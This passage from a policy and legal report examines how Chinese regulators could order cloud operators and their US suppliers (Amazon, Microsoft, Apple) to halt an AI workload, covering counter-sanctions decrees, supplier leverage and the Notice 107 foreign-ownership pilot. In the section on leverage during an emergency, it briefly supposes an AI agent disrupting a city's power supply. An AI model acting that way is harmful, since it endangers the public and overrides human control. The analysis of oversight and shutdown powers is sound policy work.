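Whether Amazon "controls" data in Beijing is debatable. In disputes over documents, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain them, and others ask whether it could obtain them in practice. The customer agreement helps Amazon on the first test because it defines the China network as equipment and software within Sinnet's control. On the second, a judge would ask who has administrator access. Apple would find it harder to deny control under either test because it said in 2021 that it controlled the iCloud encryption keys.

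China would probably resist such a demand. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. In May 2026 China also banned everyone in the country from helping a European Union subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The investigators had reportedly demanded extensive information from Chinese banks.

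### Chinese penalties for cutting off a partner

A supplier that obeyed Washington could be punished in China. In April 2026, the State Council issued two decrees that, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), organise and expand tools China had developed since 2020.

Decree 834 protects supply chains. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, which includes an English translation, gives the example of a foreign company that stops supplying a Chinese partner to comply with foreign law. Article 15 lets the government investigate such a company, restrict its trade and investment, and forbid Chinese organisations to deal with it. The measures can extend to companies that the foreign company controls. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) also lists visa suspensions.

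Officials would still have to show that the conduct caused or threatened material harm to China's industrial or supply chain security, which is how White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* reads Article 15. The loss of AWS's small Chinese business might not do that much harm. Harm would be easier to show for Azure if energy or transport companies depended on it.

Punishing the supplier could also make the operator's problem worse. If China forbade its companies to deal with Amazon, Article 16 would require Sinnet to obey, and Sinnet would lose any remaining chance of getting updates. Threatening a supplier's other business works better. Apple has the most to lose, since it sells and makes so many of its devices in China.

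Decree 835 targets foreign laws that reach into China. According to the State Council of China, the decree bars any organisation from enforcing, or helping to enforce, a foreign measure that China considers unlawful, and lets Chinese companies harmed by such a measure sue whoever enforces it. The European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised the decree's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", according to the South China Morning Post's *How China is reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*.

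On 2 May 2026, the Ministry of Commerce forbade anyone in China to apply the American sanctions against the five refineries. It acted under rules from 2021 that it had never used in this way before. If Washington sanctioned Sinnet, a similar order could forbid Amazon's Beijing subsidiary to stop supporting Sinnet, while American law required Amazon to stop.

The subsidiary would also be the natural target of a lawsuit. Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled company, has sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million that they blocked or gave up under US sanctions. Morrison Foerster lists both cases as pending. According to Zhong Lun, in an earlier case in Nanjing, a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign business that had suspended payments because of another country's sanctions.

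Operators face the same conflict on a smaller scale. Clause 11.6 of the AWS customer agreements requires each party to comply with applicable sanctions and export controls. If Amazon warned Sinnet about American sanctions and Sinnet suspended a Chinese customer as a result, that customer might sue Sinnet.

### Refusing or reversing a halt order

Amazon could refuse to help Sinnet carry out a Chinese halt order. The counter-sanctions decrees deal with foreign measures and interrupted trade, so they would not directly require Amazon to help. They could become relevant if Washington had told Amazon to refuse.

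Amazon's engineers could undo a shutdown only if they had working administrator access. If an engineer in Seattle restarted Qinghe's machines after Sinnet had stopped them, Sinnet could, without Amazon's consent, disable the engineer's account, cut the engineer's connection, or switch off the servers, most of which Sinnet probably owns.

Amazon's employees in China are subject to Chinese law, so they would find it hard to resist a halt order. An executive in Seattle who told them to undo one would be asking them to take a personal risk for the company.

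### Leverage before and during an emergency

The best argument that suppliers still have power is that they can influence what is agreed in the months before an order. Sinnet and Blue Cloud both depend on their supplier's technology for much of their income, so their managers have reason to consult the supplier before agreeing to a new monitoring system or a standing procedure for shutdowns. The regulator also has reason to be careful. China wants multinational companies to invest, and many of them use these clouds because they already use AWS or Azure elsewhere. A supplier that objected to a vague or sweeping procedure might well get a narrower one. It could also decide whether to build the tools that would let an operator stop AI training selectively.

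Very little of this would help in the first hours of an emergency. If an AI agent in the Beijing region began disrupting a city's power supply, officials would call Sinnet, whose managers would be thinking about their licence and the police, not about future software updates. Amazon's lawyers could not end the technology agreement in time, and ending it wouldn't restart machines that Sinnet had shut down. The US government could hardly issue an order before Sinnet had acted.

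Refusing to help might make the shutdown larger, since Sinnet's staff could cut power to a whole data hall if they couldn't find the agent's machines.

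## Foreign-owned licences in the pilot zones since 2024

Since late 2024, foreign companies have been able to apply to wholly own cloud businesses in four parts of China. MIIT's Notice 107, issued on 8 April 2024, removed the foreign ownership limits in those areas for data center services, including public cloud. Under these rules, Amazon could in principle run its Beijing region itself, and a halt order would then go directly to an Amazon company.

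### What Notice 107 opened

The notice followed narrower local experiments. In November 2023, for example, the State Council let Beijing lift foreign ownership limits on app stores and internet access services, according to Han Kun (2024). *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology’s Notice on Launching Pilot Work* (Sabio, 2024) is a translation of the notice and its annex. The pilot programme covers data centers, content delivery networks, internet access, online data and transaction processing, and some information services. It still excludes news, publishing, audio and video, and online culture.

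Lawyers noticed that these were the main components of a full cloud service. Global Law Office's *Wholly Foreign Owned Cloud Service in China Becomes Feasible* gave the hypothetical example of Amazon owning AWS outright in China.

The pilot areas are all of Beijing, all of Shenzhen, Hainan province except the municipality of Sansha, and the Pudong New Area and Lin-gang Special Area in Shanghai. MIIT approved the four areas' plans on 23 October 2024, and companies could then apply, according to White & Case.

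A foreign-owned company must register in a pilot area and keep its facilities, rented or bought, there. It may sell data center and cloud services to customers anywhere in China, but internet access only within the area. A Chinese company with a nationwide internet data center licence can open data centers in many provinces, but a foreign investor that wanted them in both Beijing and Shenzhen would need a separate company, with its own permit, in each city.

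MIIT gives successful applicants a pilot approval in place of the ordinary licence. White & Case presume that it has the same legal effect and expect it to last five years. Most of the other conditions also apply to Chinese applicants, and a new company must also show that it has paid social insurance for at least three employees for a month. But regulators have reviewed the applications cautiously. Li (2025), in *Data Centers*, writes that they examine factors including the source of funding, server locations, data protection, cybersecurity, and energy and water efficiency.

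Under the pilot's exit clause, MIIT may narrow the range of services open to foreigners in an area, or end the area's pilot early, if companies there often break the law, risks build up or supervision becomes difficult. A foreign-owned cloud in Shenzhen could therefore lose its business partly because of other companies' violations. However, the clause would be poorly suited to halting a service abruptly, because the area has to arrange for existing users to move elsewhere.

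### Who has received approval

MIIT announced the first 13 approvals on 28 February 2025. Four went to companies in Beijing, four in Shanghai, three in Shenzhen and two in Hainan, according to Jiefang Daily's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025). The recipients included Siemens, the business data company Dun & Bradstreet and the German IT company T-Systems.

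None of the 13 appeared to be a data center operator. White & Case learned from MIIT and its local branches that most had permission to provide information services. Xinhua's *China approves pilot operations in value-added telecom services run by 13* (2025) gave internet access and information services as examples. Jiefang Daily stressed that the pilot opened both IDC and IRCS to investors from outside Hong Kong and Macau, but it expected the four Shanghai companies to work on digital healthcare, financial technology and human resources. That sounds more like selling their own online services than renting out computers.

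Approvals then came much faster. By mid-July 2025, Beijing had ten approved enterprises, or 40 per cent of the national total, which implies about 25 nationwide, according to Beijing Daily's *Ten Foreign-funded Enterprises Approved for Value-added Telecommunications Services Pilot* (2025). By 3 June 2026, the national total was 166, according to Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026).

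It is unclear how many of the 166 companies are allowed to run a data center or a cloud. MIIT listed data center services among those the companies can offer, so at least one approval probably covers them, but the ministry's announcement did not break the approvals down by service. *MIIT Released an Update on the Progress of the VATs Opening-Up Pilot*, from USITO, an American technology industry office in China, says that the more than 3,100 foreign-invested telecom companies in China together cover all ten categories of value-added service. At least one of them therefore has permission for data center services, but that company could be a Hong Kong joint venture or a Hainan business that got its licence under the older exceptions.

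Tesla is the best-known applicant for a data center approval. In early 2025, some applicants had passed the local review and were waiting for MIIT's final decision, but White & Case knew of none that had received it.

There is no public report that Amazon, Microsoft or Apple has applied for or received a pilot approval. MIIT announced the June 2026 total without company names, so any of the three could be among the approved companies. But Sinnet and NWCD were still running AWS's China regions in September 2026, when AgentCore launched there, and Apple's terms from the same month still name a Guizhou company as iCloud's operator. If either company has an approval, it has not yet used it to replace a local partner.

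In October 2025, the National Foreign Trade Council, a US business association, told the US government that foreign companies were still shut out of data center services nationwide and that the pilot was too limited (NFTC, 2025). The council lobbies against trade barriers and has reason to stress them, but its description of the location rule matches the text of the notice.

Notice 107 provides for adding areas to the pilot later. In November 2026 MIIT and two other agencies promised to advance the pilot in a steady and orderly way, which suggests that they did not plan to open the whole country soon. An analyst at Omdia told Jiang that he did not expect the pilot to have much effect on the domestic market, where competition in the newly opened services was already fierce.

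### Where the partner-run clouds are

The location rule would split AWS's Chinese business in two and exclude iCloud as it now stands.

| Service | Location | Could the supplier own it under the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Beijing Region | Beijing | Yes, with MIIT's approval |
| AWS Ningxia Region | Ningxia | No |
| Azure in China | Probably Beijing and Shanghai, at least in part | Any Beijing sites, and any Shanghai sites in Pudong or Lin-gang |
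| iCloud in mainland China | Guizhou, perhaps with storage elsewhere | Not without moving to a pilot area |

If Amazon took over the Beijing region, NWCD would still have to run the one in Ningxia. This could work because a different company already runs each region. But Amazon's Beijing company could not rent machines in Ningxia to provide its own service, even as a backup. NFTC describes this problem in general terms, as a commercial and technical difficulty for providers with connected data centers inside and outside the pilot areas.

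An order to halt service to a customer with machines in both regions would still have to go to two companies, Amazon's own subsidiary and a Chinese operator. Officials could no longer expect a suspension in one region to spread to the other unless Amazon's new customer agreement kept the clauses that let Sinnet and NWCD tell each other about suspensions and act on them.

Azure's data centers are harder to locate. The table relies on security certificates for sites in Beijing and Shanghai that probably belong to Blue Cloud's parent. Azure may not use those buildings, or may use others as well. If Azure runs from both cities, Microsoft would need two companies and two approvals to replace Blue Cloud, which now runs the whole service. A site in western Shanghai would not qualify.

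Apple could serve every iCloud user on the mainland from a single pilot area, because the location rule applies only to facilities. But it would have to move their data out of Guizhou, where it had promised to invest in data centers.

### A halt order with no Chinese partner

Suppose an Amazon subsidiary held the pilot approval for the Beijing region, and the Beijing Communications Administration wanted to stop Qinghe Robotics' training run. The regulator would send the order to the subsidiary, whose managers and engineers in Beijing would have to carry it out. The regulator dealt directly with AWS before Sinnet took over.

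The subsidiary's legal position would be much clearer than it is now. Notice 107 requires holders of a pilot approval to accept and cooperate with supervision by the telecom regulator and other authorities. The subsidiary would also be the network operator under the Cybersecurity Law, so officials would not have to argue about whether its support work amounted to managing the network.

Direct ownership would remove some of the likely causes of delay. If the subsidiary's staff couldn't find or stop Qinghe's 40 machines, they could ask the colleagues who wrote the software, without going through another company. Unlike Sinnet, they would have no reason to play down Amazon's role, because Amazon would be running the service on its own permit. Since all the facilities would be in Beijing, a single local regulator could supervise them.

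Amazon would also have more to lose by refusing a halt order if it owned the service. Under the present arrangement, it risks its fees and its relationship with Sinnet, while Sinnet risks the licence. As the owner, Amazon would risk the permit, all the income from the region, and any machines and buildings it had bought.

But an owner can interfere in ways that a supplier can't. Amazon could replace the subsidiary's managers, or tell them to wait while lawyers in Seattle studied the order. The US government could also intervene more easily, by pressing Amazon to give instructions to a business it owned. Amazon could hardly argue in an American court that it had no control over the data in Beijing.

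Who could carry out a halt order would depend largely on where the administrators worked. Applicants must show social insurance payments for three employees, but this rule doesn't require those employees to be able to stop a virtual machine. A foreign cloud company could meet it with a manager, a lawyer and a salesperson in Beijing, and run the control plane from abroad. Its local staff would then receive the order and forward it to people Chinese officials could not easily reach. Regulators may try to prevent this when they review an applicant's cybersecurity plans, but the published conditions do not expressly require local control of administrator accounts.

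Even then, the parent could not protect the workload for long, because the servers would be in a pilot area, where the police could order the local staff to switch them off. The pilot also lets foreign companies rent their facilities, so there might be a Chinese landlord who could cut the power.

Direct ownership would probably make a routine order against one customer easier to carry out, as long as the subsidiary had its own engineers with administrator rights. But if Washington opposed an order, Chinese officials could rely more on Sinnet than on a subsidiary, because Sinnet's owners and managers are in China and Amazon can't dismiss them.

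### Why a supplier might keep its partner

White & Case recommend direct ownership to foreign investors because it gives them more effective control, lower administrative costs and less regulatory uncertainty. The owner would also not have to share revenue with an operator. A company that already has a partner would take on new responsibilities if it switched to direct ownership.

The local partner now handles the government's demands. When Sinnet told customers to remove unapproved VPNs in 2017, Amazon could say that compliance was Sinnet's responsibility. Apple has a stronger reason to keep its partner, GCBD, because Apple reportedly believed that GCBD's role shielded it from the American ban on giving data to Chinese law enforcement. If Apple ran iCloud in China itself, Chinese police would send their requests to an Apple company, which might have to break one country's law to obey the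 other's.

A foreign owner might also find it harder to sell to some Chinese customers. NFTC complains that China has hurt American suppliers by pushing government bodies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure towards technology it considers "secure and controllable". In 2023 the American chipmaker Micron failed a cybersecurity review, and China told critical infrastructure operators to stop buying its products. Azure is still American technology when a Chinese company operates it, but the arrangement may reassure a power company that somebody under Chinese control can keep the service running. Microsoft has the most reason to worry, since it recommends the Chinese version of Azure to these customers.

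Leaving a partner would also be expensive. Amazon would have to buy or replace the Beijing hardware that Sinnet owns and move every customer to a new contract, reversing what it did in 2016 and 2017. Sinnet depends on its cloud revenue, so it would have little reason to help. In return, Amazon would get a permit that probably lasts five years, under a pilot that MIIT can cut back.

Companies that have no cloud partner in China don't face these costs, so they are more likely to be the first to use the pilot. If Tesla obtained a data center approval and ran AI workloads under it, officials who wanted to stop the workloads would go directly to Tesla's Chinese subsidiary, which would hold the permit and own the workloads.
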